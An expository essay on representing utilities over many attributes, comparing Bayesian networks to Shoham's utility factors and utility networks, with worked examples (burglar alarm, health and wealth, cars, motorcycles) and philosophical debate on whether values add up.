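# Utility factors, utility networks, and the search for a counterpart to causality in preferences

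## Utility over many attributes, and why Bayesian networks are modular

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Decision theorists use such functions to model choice under uncertainty, where an action may lead to any of several outcomes. Most outcomes that matter have many features, so decision theorists describe them by their attributes, each of which is a single variable. The attributes of a job, for example, include its salary, city, colleagues and commute. The number of possible outcomes grows so quickly with the number of attributes that nobody could state a utility for each outcome.

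Probabilities raise the same difficulty, which Bayesian networks handle well. A Bayesian network is a graph that splits a large probability distribution into small tables, and people can usually draw one because its arrows follow cause and effect. Starting in the mid-1990s, several computer scientists tried to build something similar for utilities.

### Lotteries and expected utility

In decision theory, a lottery is any probability distribution over outcomes. If p(s) is the probability of outcome s and u(s) is its utility, the expected utility of the lottery is the sum of p(s) × u(s) over all outcomes. An agent that follows the theory prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

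The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

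So the spacing of the numbers matters as well as their order. In the first version, the utility of carrying the umbrella is halfway between the utilities of the worst and best outcomes, so the walker would leave it behind only if the chance of staying dry were above one half. In the second, that utility is only a third of the way from worst to best, so a 0.4 chance is enough.

The zero and the unit, however, are arbitrary. Replacing u with a·u + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number (a positive affine transformation), changes the expected utility of every lottery from EU to a·EU + b, so comparisons between lotteries stay the same. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Standard theory derives utilities from the agent's preferences over lotteries. If the preferences meet fairly weak conditions of rationality, some utility function represents them, and any other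 function that represents them is a positive affine transformation of it. Bacchus and Grove (1995), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, note that with N outcomes, a probability distribution therefore has N − 1 free numbers, because the probabilities must sum to one, and a utility function has N − 2, because the agent may choose the zero and the unit freely.

The number of outcomes quickly becomes unmanageable as attributes are added. With n yes/no attributes there are 2^n outcomes, so ten attributes give 1,024 outcomes and 1,022 free utilities, and thirty give more than a billion of each.

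### The burglar alarm

The standard example of how a graph keeps such numbers manageable comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Probabilistic Reasoning* made it familiar to students. A house has a burglar alarm. A burglary usually sets it off, and a minor earthquake sometimes does. Two neighbours, John and Mary, have promised to call the owner at work if they hear it. John sometimes mistakes the telephone's ring for the alarm, and Mary sometimes misses the alarm because she likes loud music.

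There are five yes/no variables here, so a full table of joint probabilities has 2^5 − 1 = 31 free numbers. The Bayesian network has an arrow from Burglary to Alarm, one from Earthquake to Alarm, and one from Alarm to each neighbour's call. A variable at the tail of an arrow is a "parent" of the variable at its head. Each variable needs only a small table with its probability for every combination of its parents' values, and the joint probability is the product of the entries:

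P(B, E, A, J, M) = P(B) × P(E) × P(A | B, E) × P(J | A) × P(M | A)

For instance, the probability that the alarm sounds, both neighbours ring, and there is neither a burglary nor an earthquake is 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.998, or about 0.0006. Burglary and Earthquake take one number each, Alarm takes four (one for each combination of its two parents), and the calls take two each. The network therefore needs ten numbers, while the full table needs 31. The difference grows with the size of the network. Russell and Norvig calculate that a network of thirty variables with five parents each needs 960 numbers, while the full table needs over a billion.

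The saving comes entirely from independence. Any joint distribution can be written as a product in which each variable depends on all those before it in some order. For five yes/no variables, this product takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 numbers, as many as the full joint table. It takes fewer when a variable is independent of some earlier variables given the others. For example, once the owner knows whether the alarm sounded, learning of an earthquake doesn't change the probability that John calls, so Earthquake can be dropped from John's table.

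### Four jobs that causality does

Someone has to know which conditions to strike out, and causality helps by guiding the choice of parents. It also gives the arrows a direction that the probabilities alone may leave open, explains why the independences hold, and allows one mechanism to change while the rest of the network stays the same.

To choose parents, a person puts the variables in some order and then picks, for each one, those earlier variables that influence it directly. If causes come before effects, the picking is easy. A burglary affects Mary's behaviour only through the alarm, so Alarm is her one parent. Suppose instead that the person starts with the calls. John now needs Mary as a parent, since a call from her makes it likelier that the alarm sounded and hence that he rings too. Alarm needs both callers. Earthquake needs Alarm and also Burglary, because a burglary would already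 account for the noise. The lecture slides of UMass Amherst's *Representing Knowledge with Bayesian Networks* (2011) count the cost:

| Variable | Parents, causes first | Numbers | Parents, calls first | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | none | 1 | Alarm | 2 |
| Earthquake | none | 1 | Alarm, Burglary | 4 |
| Alarm | Burglary, Earthquake | 4 | Mary, John | 4 |
| John calls | Alarm | 2 | Mary | 2 |
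| Mary calls | Alarm | 2 | none | 1 |
| Total | | 10 | | 13 |

A worse order (Mary, John, Earthquake, Burglary, Alarm) needs all 31 probabilities. All of these networks can represent exactly the same distribution, but the bad orders are wasteful and require odd judgments, such as the probability of an earthquake given a burglary and a silent alarm. How much people rely on causality when building these networks is a psychological question, and the evidence in these texts is modest. Russell and Norvig cite work by Tversky and Kahneman in which expert physicians preferred to judge the probability of a symptom given its cause, and the slides include the remark that causal models "seem hardwired for humans". In *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks*, Shoham (1997) finds it hard to imagine how anyone would arrive at the alarm network without thinking about causes. His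 view is useful evidence because he distrusts a purely causal reading of Bayesian networks.

The probabilities in a network don't determine which way its arrows point. Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, his own contribution to the textbook, uses the smallest possible network, Fire → Smoke, to show this. Suppose that fire has probability 0.1, and that smoke has probability 0.9 with a fire and 0.1 without. By Bayes' rule, which turns a conditional probability around, smoke has probability 0.18, and fire has probability 0.5 given smoke and about 0.012 given none. A network with the arrow Smoke → Fire and these three new numbers has the same joint distribution as the original. Yet we all know that putting out the fire stops the smoke and that clearing the smoke does not stop the fire. Druzdzel and Simon (1993), in *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks*, report that some theorists concluded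 from such reversals that the arrows have no inherent connection with causality. That is correct for the bare formalism. Pearl's remedy is to ask the expert which of the two variables responds to the other, since knowing only that they are dependent doesn't settle the arrow's direction.

Independence does settle some directions. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, showed that two graphs can represent exactly the same distributions if and only if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same "v-structures", places where two arrows meet at one variable and no link joins their tails. This graphical test remains the basic result, and *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) builds on it to study how much causal structure the independences can reveal. In the alarm network, Burglary → Alarm ← Earthquake is a v-structure.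 Because of it, no arrow in the network can be reversed without adding or removing a v-structure, so the independences fix the direction of every arrow. If earthquakes are left out of the model, the v-structure disappears, and four different sets of arrows fit the remaining four variables equally well, including one in which Mary's call leads to the alarm and the alarm to the burglary. Extra assumptions about the form of the dependence can sometimes narrow the choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains, but without them, only the independences can distinguish between graphs over variables with finitely many values.

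Causality also explains the independences, which a table of probabilities can only display. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, treats each variable as the output of a mechanism that combines its parents with a random disturbance, with the disturbances independent of one another. It follows that once a variable's direct causes are known, it is independent of everything except its own effects. If the owner already knows whether the alarm sounded, learning of an earthquake gives no further information about John, because the earthquake can affect him only through the alarm. The same account explains why burglaries and earthquakes, which are otherwise independent, become dependent once the alarm has sounded, since evidence for one makes the other less necessary to explain the alarm.

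Philosophers have found cases where the rule fails even though the graph shows the causes correctly. This can happen when a common cause is recorded too coarsely. If the alarm has several volumes but the network records only "on" or "off", John's call is still a clue to how loud the alarm was, and so to whether Mary heard it. Certain measurements in quantum physics also break the rule, and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright has argued that it need not hold where processes are truly random. The rule seems to hold well enough for most everyday systems with well-chosen variables.

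A network is modular in the full sense when a change to one part of the world requires changing only the table for that part. Suppose Mary moves out and a neighbour with better hearing moves in. In the causal network, the owner replaces the two numbers in Mary's table and leaves the other eight alone. In the network that starts from the calls, the owner has to replace seven numbers in three tables, even though nothing about John or the alarm has changed: the probabilities of Mary's call, of John's call given hers, and of the alarm given both. Pearl makes the same point with a lawn sprinkler. An engineer represents a broken sprinkler by deleting the links at its node and keeping everything else.

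Deliberate actions work in the same way. If the owner presses the alarm's test button, the product loses the factor P(A | B, E) and keeps the rest:

P(B, E, J, M | the owner sets off A) = P(B) × P(E) × P(J | A) × P(M | A)

The neighbours call as they would for any alarm, but a burglary is no more likely than before. Hearing the alarm go off by itself would have made a burglary more likely. Only a network whose arrows follow the causal mechanisms predicts this correctly, so Fire → Smoke differs in an important way from Smoke → Fire, even though both encode the same probabilities.

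### Independence between attributes

Utilities have independence conditions of their own, and decision analysts had worked them out well before anyone thought of drawing them as graphs. Bacchus and Grove explain the two main ones with an agent who cares about health and wealth:

| | Wealthy | Not wealthy |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 2 |
| Not healthy | 1 | 0 |

A set of attributes is *utility independent* of the rest if the agent's preferences over lotteries on those attributes do not depend on the values at which the others are held fixed. One can then state the preferences *ceteris paribus*, with all else equal. Suppose the agent's wealth is fixed and p is the probability of being healthy. The expected utility is 1 + 4p if the agent is wealthy and 2p if not. Both increase with p, so the agent prefers the lottery with the better chance of health in either case. If health is fixed instead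 and p is the probability of being wealthy, the expected utility is 2 + 3p if the agent is healthy and p if not. Both again increase with p, so each attribute is utility independent of the other.

The condition fails when changing the fixed value of another attribute reverses a preference. The walker in the earlier example prefers to have an umbrella in the rain but not in dry weather, so carrying an umbrella is not utility independent of the weather. The condition can also hold in one direction and fail in the other. If the walker assigns 4 to rain with an umbrella and keeps the other utilities at 5 for dry weather with one, 0 for rain without one and 10 for dry weather without one, then dry weather is better with or without the umbrella, and the weather is utility independent of the umbrella. This limits the analogy with probabilistic independence, which is always mutual.

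*Additive independence* is a much stronger condition. It holds when the agent cares only about the separate probabilities of each attribute, not about any correlation between them. Bacchus and Grove test it with two lotteries. One gives probability 1/4 to each of the four outcomes. The other gives 1/2 to being healthy and wealthy and 1/2 to being neither. Both give a 1/2 chance of health and a 1/2 chance of wealth, but the first has expected utility (5 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2 and the second has (5 + 0)/2 = 5/2. The agent prefers the second lottery, where health and wealth come together, so the two attributes are not additively independent, even though they are utility independent.

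Additive independence holds exactly when the utility function is a sum of terms, one for each attribute. In a two-by-two table, this requires the two diagonals to have equal sums. Here the sums are 5 + 0 = 5 and 2 + 1 = 3, so the condition fails. Shoham points out that lowering the top entry from 5 to 3 would make them equal. Health would then add 2 and wealth would add 1, whether or not the other is present.

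The original table also has a compact form, which appears when 1 is added to every entry. This changes no preference, and the numbers become 6, 3, 2 and 1, which are products in which health multiplies the utility by 3 and wealth by 2. Bacchus and Grove cite a theorem that generalises the point. If every subset of the attributes is utility independent of its complement, the utility function is either a sum of one-attribute terms or a product of them plus a constant. Ten yes/no attributes then need nine free numbers for a sum or ten for a product, instead of 1,022. If only each single attribute is utility independent of the rest, the theorem gives a weaker result, and the number of constants may still grow exponentially.

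Under conditions between these extremes, utilities add up only once some other attributes are fixed, or only across overlapping groups of attributes. The savings are comparable in size to those of the alarm network, but getting them requires knowing which independences hold. Bacchus and Grove were hopeful because these are judgments about relevance, which people seem to make fairly well. But that was an impression, and when people judge independence for probabilities, they can use causes as a guide.

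In the health and wealth table, wealth is worth 3 to the agent in health and 1 in sickness, while health is worth 4 in wealth and 2 in poverty. The difference is 2 either way, so the table gives no reason to draw an arrow from health to wealth rather than the reverse. Nor is there a causal relation, like the one between fire and smoke, to settle the direction. Shoham thought that purpose, or wanting one thing for the sake of another, could take the place of causes. Others looked elsewhere or gave up arrows altogether. A counterpart to causality would guide a person in linking attributes, give the links a direction, explain why some attributes do not interact, and leave the rest of a utility function unchanged when a single desire changes.

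## Utility factors: giving utility the structure of probability

Decision analysts had long compared utility independence to probabilistic independence. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives gives the two similar roles. Shoham argued that the comparison is misleading because "conditional utility" can mean two things, and decision analysts had developed the one less like conditional probability.

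Shoham imagines a meal-planning program that has to work out how much John would value beef as a main course. The program might need the utility of beef given that the starter is salmon mousse, or given that John is vegetarian. The starter is a fact about the world, so the program only has to look up a different outcome in the same utility function. John's vegetarianism is a fact about his preferences, so the program has to change the utility function itself. Shoham calls these the objective and subjective senses of conditional utility. He compares them to a distinction from database research, between updating a database because the world has changed and revising it because one has learned more about the world.

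Shoham thought that only the subjective sense works like conditional probability. A homeowner who learns that the alarm sounded rules out every possibility in which it stayed silent, then scales up the remaining probabilities until they sum to one. Shoham wanted to treat satisfaction the same way, by ruling out the sources that turn out to give John none and dividing the total among the rest. This makes sense only if satisfaction comes in separate portions that add up to a fixed total, and most utility functions over attributes don't obviously have such portions.

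### Factors and their weights

Shoham therefore starts from a very simple kind of utility function, which he calls "take it or leave it". Every attribute is a yes/no variable, equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent, and each one that is present adds a fixed amount:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

The attributes of such a function are its utility factors. Shoham thinks of them as the basic ingredients of a person's satisfaction. The additive version of the health and wealth table, whose top entry is 3, has this form, with weights of 2 and 1.

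A utility distribution is a function of this kind whose weights k₁, …, kₙ lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. For example, dividing the weights for health and wealth by 3 gives 2/3 and 1/3. The utility of a set of factors is the sum of their weights, so utility distributions follow the same rules as probability distributions over a finite set.

Shoham remarks that one can shift and rescale any weights to fit these limits. Rescaling is harmless, but shifting can change the agent's preferences. Suppose a garden adds 2 to the utility of a house and street noise takes away 1. Adding 1 to both weights would give 3 and 0, and the agent would no longer mind the noise. The safe method is to replace noise with quiet, which has a weight of +1. Every utility then rises by 1, so the preferences stay the same.

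He also suspected that no simple condition on preferences characterizes take-it-or-leave-it functions. But if the attributes are yes/no variables from the start, additive independence is enough. It makes utility a sum of one-attribute terms, and a term with only two possible values is a constant plus a fixed weight for having the attribute. The constants can be dropped because the zero of utility is arbitrary. The weights are non-negative as long as the agent never prefers lacking an attribute to having it.

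### Three cars and a Toyota

Shoham's main example is a person who values nothing except owning a Rolls-Royce, a Maserati and a Ford, with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. If he owns all three, he gets 70% of his utility from the Ford. Now suppose we learn that he takes no pleasure in British cars. All his utility must then come from the Ford and the Maserati. Shoham defines the utility of a factor set x, given that all utility comes from a factor set y, by copying the formula for conditional probability:

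u(x | y) = u(x ∩ y) / u(y)

The Ford's share is now 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or about 0.78 (the paper prints 7.77, a misplaced decimal point). The Maserati's share rises from 0.2 to about 0.22, so the ratio of the two shares is still 7 to 2.

Subjective independence follows the same pattern. A factor set x is independent of y if u(x | y) = u(x), which means that x contributes the same share when all utility comes from y as it did before. The Ford is not independent of the non-British cars, since its share goes from 0.7 to 0.78. It could hardly be otherwise: if x lies wholly inside y, and y has less than the full weight, the share of x has to go up. Independence needs two classifications that cut across each other, and Shoham adds a Toyota to get them. He then compares cars from English-speaking countries with European cars. These weights give the result he describes:

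| | European | Not European |
|---|---|---|
| From an English-speaking country | Rolls-Royce, 1/3 | Ford, 1/3 |
| From elsewhere | Maserati, 1/6 | Toyota, 1/6 |

Cars from English-speaking countries provide 2/3 of the total utility. They also provide 2/3 of the utility from European cars, because the Rolls-Royce contributes 1/3 of the total and European cars together contribute 1/2. The independence is mutual, as it is for probabilities, since European cars provide half of the total utility and half of the utility from cars made in English-speaking countries. Classical utility independence can hold in one direction without holding in the other, as in the example of the umbrella and the weather.

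Mutual independence also makes a compact network possible. In the table, the two numbers 2/3 and 1/2 determine all four weights. If ten yes/no classifications of this kind were fully independent of one another, ten numbers would determine 1,024 weights. This saving differs from the one additive independence gives, because the cars' utilities add up whatever their weights are, while Shoham's condition concerns the pattern among the weights.

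Mathematically, the parallel with probability is exact, but the two kinds of conditioning have different justifications. A person who gives rain a probability of 0.1 and then learns that the day stayed dry has not made a mistake. A weight of 0.1 on the Rolls-Royce, however, means that the owner likes it a little, not that there is a one-in-ten chance he likes it. If we learn that he takes no pleasure in British cars, either the weight was wrong or his tastes have changed. The formula also keeps his other tastes in their old proportions, which may be wrong. If he stopped liking British cars because they break down, he may well think less of the Maserati too.

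### States, factors and expected utility

Decision theory needs probabilities as well as utilities. *A Symmetric View of Utilities and Probabilities* (Shoham, 1997) combines them in a structure called a bi-distribution, which Shoham developed almost a year before the paper on utility networks. A bi-distribution has a probability distribution over states, a utility distribution over factors, and undirected links between states and factors. The utility of a state is the total weight of the factors linked to it. In the additive version of the health and wealth example, the state of being healthy and wealthy is linked to both factors, and the state of being neither is linked to none.

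States and factors generally have to be different sets, because they add up in different ways. Exactly one state is actual, so the probability of being in one of two states is the sum of their probabilities. Several factors can be present together, so their probabilities don't add. For example, an agent may have a 0.6 chance of health and a 0.6 chance of wealth, which sum to 1.2. The utilities of states don't add either. In the additive table, being healthy and wealthy is worth 3 and being healthy and poor is worth 2, but an agent can't be in both states at once and receive 5.

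Pairs of a state and a factor, on the other hand, are additive in both respects. If p(s) is the probability of a state and k(f) the weight of a factor, then

expected utility = the sum of p(s) × k(f) over all linked pairs

With four equally likely states and weights of 2/3 for health and 1/3 for wealth, each factor is linked to two states, so the expected utility is 2 × (1/4 × 2/3) + 2 × (1/4 × 1/3) = 1/2. Grouping the linked state-factor pairs by state gives the usual formula, while grouping them by factor gives the sum of each factor's weight times the probability that the factor is present. The result can also be read as the probability that a state drawn according to p and a factor drawn independently according to k are linked. Shoham admits that such state-factor pairs rarely correspond to anything intuitive. *Utility-Probability Duality* (Abbas and Matheson, 2003) also presents a duality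 between probability distributions and utility functions.

### Every utility function has factors

Shoham argues that this applies to more than unusually simple agents, because any utility function comes from some set of factors with a utility distribution over them. The drawback is the size of the set, which he puts between the logarithm of the number of states and the number of states.

To see why, we can order the outcomes by utility and set the lowest at zero. For each step up to a higher utility, we introduce a factor that is present in all outcomes at or above that level and give it a weight equal to the size of the step. The weights of the factors present in an outcome then sum to its utility. With N outcomes there are at most N − 1 steps, and fewer if some outcomes tie. The lower limit is log₂ N factors for N different utilities, because n factors can be present or absent in only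 2ⁿ ways. For example, ten yes/no attributes whose utilities add up need ten factors for their 1,024 outcomes, while introducing a factor for each step could require 1,023 for the same function.

In the original health and wealth table, the utilities are 0, 1, 2 and 5, so the steps are 1, 1 and 3. A more natural split gives 2 to health, 1 to wealth and another 2 to having both:

| Outcome | Utility | Staircase factors | Health, wealth and both |
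|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy and wealthy | 5 | 1 + 1 + 3 | 2 + 1 + 2 |
| Healthy, not wealthy | 2 | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Wealthy, not healthy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | none | none |

Two factors would not be enough, since 1 and 2 do not sum to 5. This one interaction therefore pushes the number of factors up to the maximum for four outcomes. (Shoham's later proposal with Piero La Mura uses products instead of sums, which suit such cases better.)

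Both sets of factors give every lottery the same expected utility, so no choice between lotteries could show which set the agent has. But they imply different utilities if the agent's tastes change. Each set contains one factor that is present only when the agent is both healthy and wealthy. If this factor stops mattering, the utility of being healthy and wealthy falls to 2 in the staircase version, the same as being healthy and poor, so money no longer matters to a healthy agent. In the natural version it falls to 3, and money still adds 1. Similarly, the networks Fire → Smoke and Smoke → Fire give the same probabilities but imply different results when someone puts out the fire.

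Goods can also partly replace each other. The textbook chapter *Preferences and Utility* gives the example of a person on holiday who would enjoy one outing in a day but not two. Suppose, in a milder case, that a museum is worth 2, a boat trip is worth 1, and doing both is worth 2.5. The two outings might share a factor worth 0.5, such as getting out of the hotel, while the museum adds 1.5 of its own and the boat adds 0.5. Together they are worth 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.5. Probabilities overlap in the same way, since the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability of both. Health and wealth, by contrast, are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Overlap cannot produce this, so the extra satisfaction needs a factor that neither provides alone.

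Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2009), in *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals*, studied a more general form of this idea. They write goals as logical formulas, give each one a weight, and add up the weights of the goals that an outcome satisfies. If every goal has the form "have all the things in the set X", they show that each utility function has exactly one set of weights:

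w(X) = the sum, over all subsets Y of X, of (−1)^(|X| − |Y|) × u(Y)

Here u(Y) is the utility of having the things in Y and nothing else, and vertical bars around a set mean the number of its members. For having both health and wealth, the weight is 5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 2, as in the natural split. For going on both outings, it is 2.5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = −0.5.

A utility distribution can't contain a negative weight, but the method used for the noisy street works here too. If we give the museum 2 and the boat 1, add a factor worth 0.5 for not doing both, and subtract 0.5 from every outcome, the utilities are again 0, 1, 2 and 2.5. Both versions fit the traveller's present choices, but this one describes someone who dislikes a rushed day, and the earlier one describes someone who is glad to leave the hotel. The museum and the boat are worth 2 and 1 if he stops minding the rush, but 1.5 and 0.5 if he stops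 caring about leaving the hotel.

The kind of goal also affects how compact the description is. Someone who packs for a flight and wants at least one of ten novels has a single factor, "at least one novel". If the only goals available are of the form "have all of these", the same utility function needs a non-zero weight for each of the 1,023 non-empty sets of novels. Uckelman and colleagues compare their languages by how compactly they represent utility functions and by how hard it is to find the best outcome. They explicitly leave aside "cognitive relevance", their term for how closely a representation matches the way people represent their own preferences.

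Factors exist for every utility function, even one filled with random numbers, so their existence is no evidence that people have them in mind. Shoham's claim that factors are the basic ingredients of satisfaction needs other support, such as correct predictions about which preferences change together. He said there was too little experience to tell whether factors would prove intuitive, but suggested that people would never need to think about single factors. A node in a utility network could stand for a large set of factors, such as "having money" or "being admired by a loved one", just as a node in a Bayesian network stands for an event such as "it rained", which covers a vast number of complete states of the world. This makes factors easier to use, but people must still know roughly which satisfactions fall into which set. Weinstein (2011), who describes a logic of preferences based on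 reasons, doubts that people can observe much of how their reasons combine into a decision.

### Do values add up?

Philosophers have debated a similar question about goodness. In 1903 G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, and called wholes whose value differs from that sum organic unities. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) gives two examples. A knife and fork are much more useful together than apart, and tasty ingredients can make a disgusting dish.

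Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, made a related complaint about a common style of moral argument. The best-known example comes from James Rachels. One man drowns his cousin. Another plans to drown his cousin but finds him already drowning, and stands by while he dies. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels concludes that the distinction between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in euthanasia either. On Brown's account, Kagan objects that such arguments covertly assume that values add, so that a feature which makes no difference in one pair of cases can make no difference in any other. Anyone who looks for utility factors can make the same mistake. In the health and wealth table, wealth adds 1 for a sick agent, and it would be wrong to conclude that it adds 1 for a healthy one.

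The usual reply is that an interaction can be a factor in its own right. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, says that he likes cycling and likes listening to music but doesn't like doing them at once. The reason is that he can't focus on either, so being able to focus is a further thing he cares about. He treats a view often ascribed to Kant in the same way. On this view happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one, which seems to rule out any fixed value for happiness. Schwarz suggests that the missing value is getting what one deserves. Brown illustrates the Kantian view with values of 6, 4, 2 and 0, and these turn out to be a plain sum of two factors:

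| | Value | From virtue | From desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Happiness matters here only because it determines whether people get what they deserve. Two factors are also the fewest that could produce four different values, so this redescription is much simpler than the staircase would be.

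Brown proves that an additive redescription is always possible, though the parts it uses are often strange. His smallest parts are propositions that each rule out just one complete possibility. If there are n complete possibilities and their values sum to S, the part that rules out possibility i gets the value S/(n − 1) minus the value of i. In the Kantian example, S is 12 and S/(n − 1) is 4. Not being both vicious and happy is worth 4, not being both vicious and unhappy is worth 2, not being both virtuous and unhappy is worth 0, and not being both virtuous and happy is worth −2. A virtuous, happy person satisfies the first three, whose values sum to 6.

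Brown considers the objection that such reverse engineering is cheating, because the values of the parts are supposed to explain the value of the whole. He answers that he is asking only whether the numbers can be made to match, and that it would be implausible to treat such uninformative parts as the source of all value. That is a reasonable defence of his theorem, but the objection is stronger against Shoham's factors, because they are meant to be what satisfaction consists of.

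Brown also explains why the two sides can seem to be arguing about different things. A quarter of a painting can hang on a wall by itself, so we can ask what it is worth alone, and the quarters' values may well not add up to the painting's. But nobody can have "both health and wealth" without having health. When a modeller adds a factor for having both, they only count the extra value as a separate part. The agent's evaluation of each outcome stays the same, and Moore's observation that health and wealth are worth more together remains true.

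If factors can be invented so freely, they need to be chosen carefully, and one danger is that they overlap. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares a small central flat with a larger and cheaper one in the suburbs. Scores for location, size and cost add up to −2 for the central flat and 0 for the suburban one. Adding a short commute and getting up later, each worth +1 for the central flat and −1 for the other, changes the totals to 0 and −2. The worse flat now wins because its good location has been counted three times.

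The opposite danger is leaving a factor out, and Schwarz proposes a test for this. Swapping one component of an outcome for another should always make things better or always make them worse, whatever the other components are. If the direction varies, as it does for happiness in the Kantian case, the list is incomplete. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that a ranking with a strong form of this property, called separability, can be represented by a sum when there are at least three attributes and some technical conditions hold. A reader of Schwarz's post pointed out that one condition often used in such proofs may fail in the Kantian case, because the values of outcomes for deserving and undeserving people might fall into two ranges with a gap between them. Schwarz agreed that this could happen but doubted that it was a serious problem.

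The test is too weak for lotteries. The original health and wealth table passes it, since each attribute is utility independent of the other. The two factors with weights 2 and 1 are enough to rank the four outcomes correctly when each is certain, but they can't account for the agent's preference for the lottery in which health and wealth come together. The search for missing factors therefore has to include choices between lotteries.

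Paul Weirich, a philosopher of decision theory, places more demands on the agent's actual desires. A possible world's intrinsic utility is how much an agent values it for its own sake. In *Intrinsic Utility's Compositionality*, Weirich (2015) argues that this utility is compositional, meaning that it depends on the values of the world's parts. Here the parts are an option's consequences and the world's other events, so replacing the consequences with others that the agent values equally leaves the world's intrinsic utility unchanged. Compositionality is weaker than additivity, since a product, such as the one behind the health and wealth table, also depends on the values of its parts.

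Elsewhere Weirich does add up values, but only those of basic intrinsic attitudes, which are desires and aversions that the agent doesn't hold because of any other desire or aversion. Someone who wants health, wants wealth, and also wants the combination for its own sake has three such attitudes, and they match the weights 2, 1 and 2. The staircase factors do not qualify. The first amounts to "being at least as well off as a sick, rich person", and anyone who wants that wants it because of the health or the money. To rule it out, we therefore have to know why the agent wants things, and two agents who make all the same choices between lotteries may want things for different reasons.

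## Purpose as the counterpart to causality

Shoham built his utility networks on people's reasons for wanting things. Because utility distributions obey the rules of probability, a Bayesian network can represent sets of factors instead of events. He worried that critics would see this as "little more than a formal exercise". People can draw the alarm network because they know what causes what, but the mathematics of factors provides no similar guide for drawing a utility network.

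His answer was teleology, the relation between a thing and the purpose for which someone wants it, which he also calls a form of "mental causality". A person who loves art wants to visit the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art because a visit would help satisfy that love, so how much they value art partly determines how much they value the museum. The arrow goes from the purpose to the thing that serves it, here from art to the museum.

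### Motorcycles, art and money

In Shoham's larger example, a person has two basic motivators, a love of art and a love of one model of BMW motorcycle, the GS-PD. Love of the motorcycle has arrows to owning one and to reading *Dirt Bike*, a magazine that covers such bikes. Love of art has arrows to visiting the museum and to owning an original de Kooning. Owning the bike and owning the painting each have an arrow to money, because both give the person a reason to want it.

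No arrow goes directly from the love of motorcycles to money, so once we know that the person wants to buy the bike, the utility of money to him is independent of how much he loves motorcycles. This makes sense because someone who wants the same bike to impress his neighbours needs just as much money.

The arrow from art to the museum could stand for any of three causal claims: that satisfying the desire to visit the museum further satisfies the love of art, that the love of art makes the person want to visit, or that it makes him go. Shoham accepts the first two but rejects the claim about action, because a utility network describes only a person's state of mind. Even someone with a passion for the GS-PD may never buy one, for reasons unrelated to his preferences.

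In the two claims he accepts, desire passes down from art to the museum, and satisfaction passes up from the museum to art. Wanting to visit is purely a fact about his mind, but whether a visit would satisfy him depends partly on the museum, which may have closed its best galleries. He wants to go because he believes the visit would satisfy him, and this belief later creates a problem for the proposal.

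### Putting numbers on the chain

Shoham gives no weights for this network, but some invented ones show how a chain of purposes would work. Suppose that 0.6 of the person's satisfaction comes from his love of motorcycles. Owning the bike accounts for 0.5 of that satisfaction and 0.1 of the rest. Money accounts for 0.8 of the satisfaction from owning the bike and 0.25 of all other satisfaction. In the notation of subjective conditional utility, these shares are:

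u(love) = 0.6

u(bike | love) = 0.5 and u(bike | not love) = 0.1

u(money | bike) = 0.8 and u(money | not bike) = 0.25

Each factor is either inside or outside each of the three sets, which makes eight combinations. Multiplying along the chain gives the weight of each combination. The last column lists a satisfaction that might belong in each.

| Love of motorcycles | Owning the bike | Money | Weight | Possible satisfaction |
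|---|---|---|---|---|
| inside | inside | inside | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.240 | riding a GS-PD he bought |
| inside | inside | outside | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.060 | riding a GS-PD he won in a raffle |
| inside | outside | inside | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.075 | watching a race from a paid seat |
| inside | outside | outside | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.225 | talking about motorcycles with friends |
| outside | inside | inside | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.032 | impressing the neighbours with a GS-PD he bought |
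| outside | inside | outside | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.008 | impressing the neighbours with one he won |
| outside | outside | inside | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.090 | eating at a good restaurant |
| outside | outside | outside | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.270 | walking in the park |

Money's share of the total is 0.437, but its share of the satisfaction from the love of motorcycles is 0.315/0.6 = 0.525, so money and the love of motorcycles are dependent. If all utility comes from owning the bike, however, money's share is 0.8 both for the part that comes from the love of motorcycles (0.24/0.30) and for the part that doesn't (0.032/0.04). The two are therefore independent given the bike, as the missing arrow requires. This reduces the seven free numbers of the full table to five.

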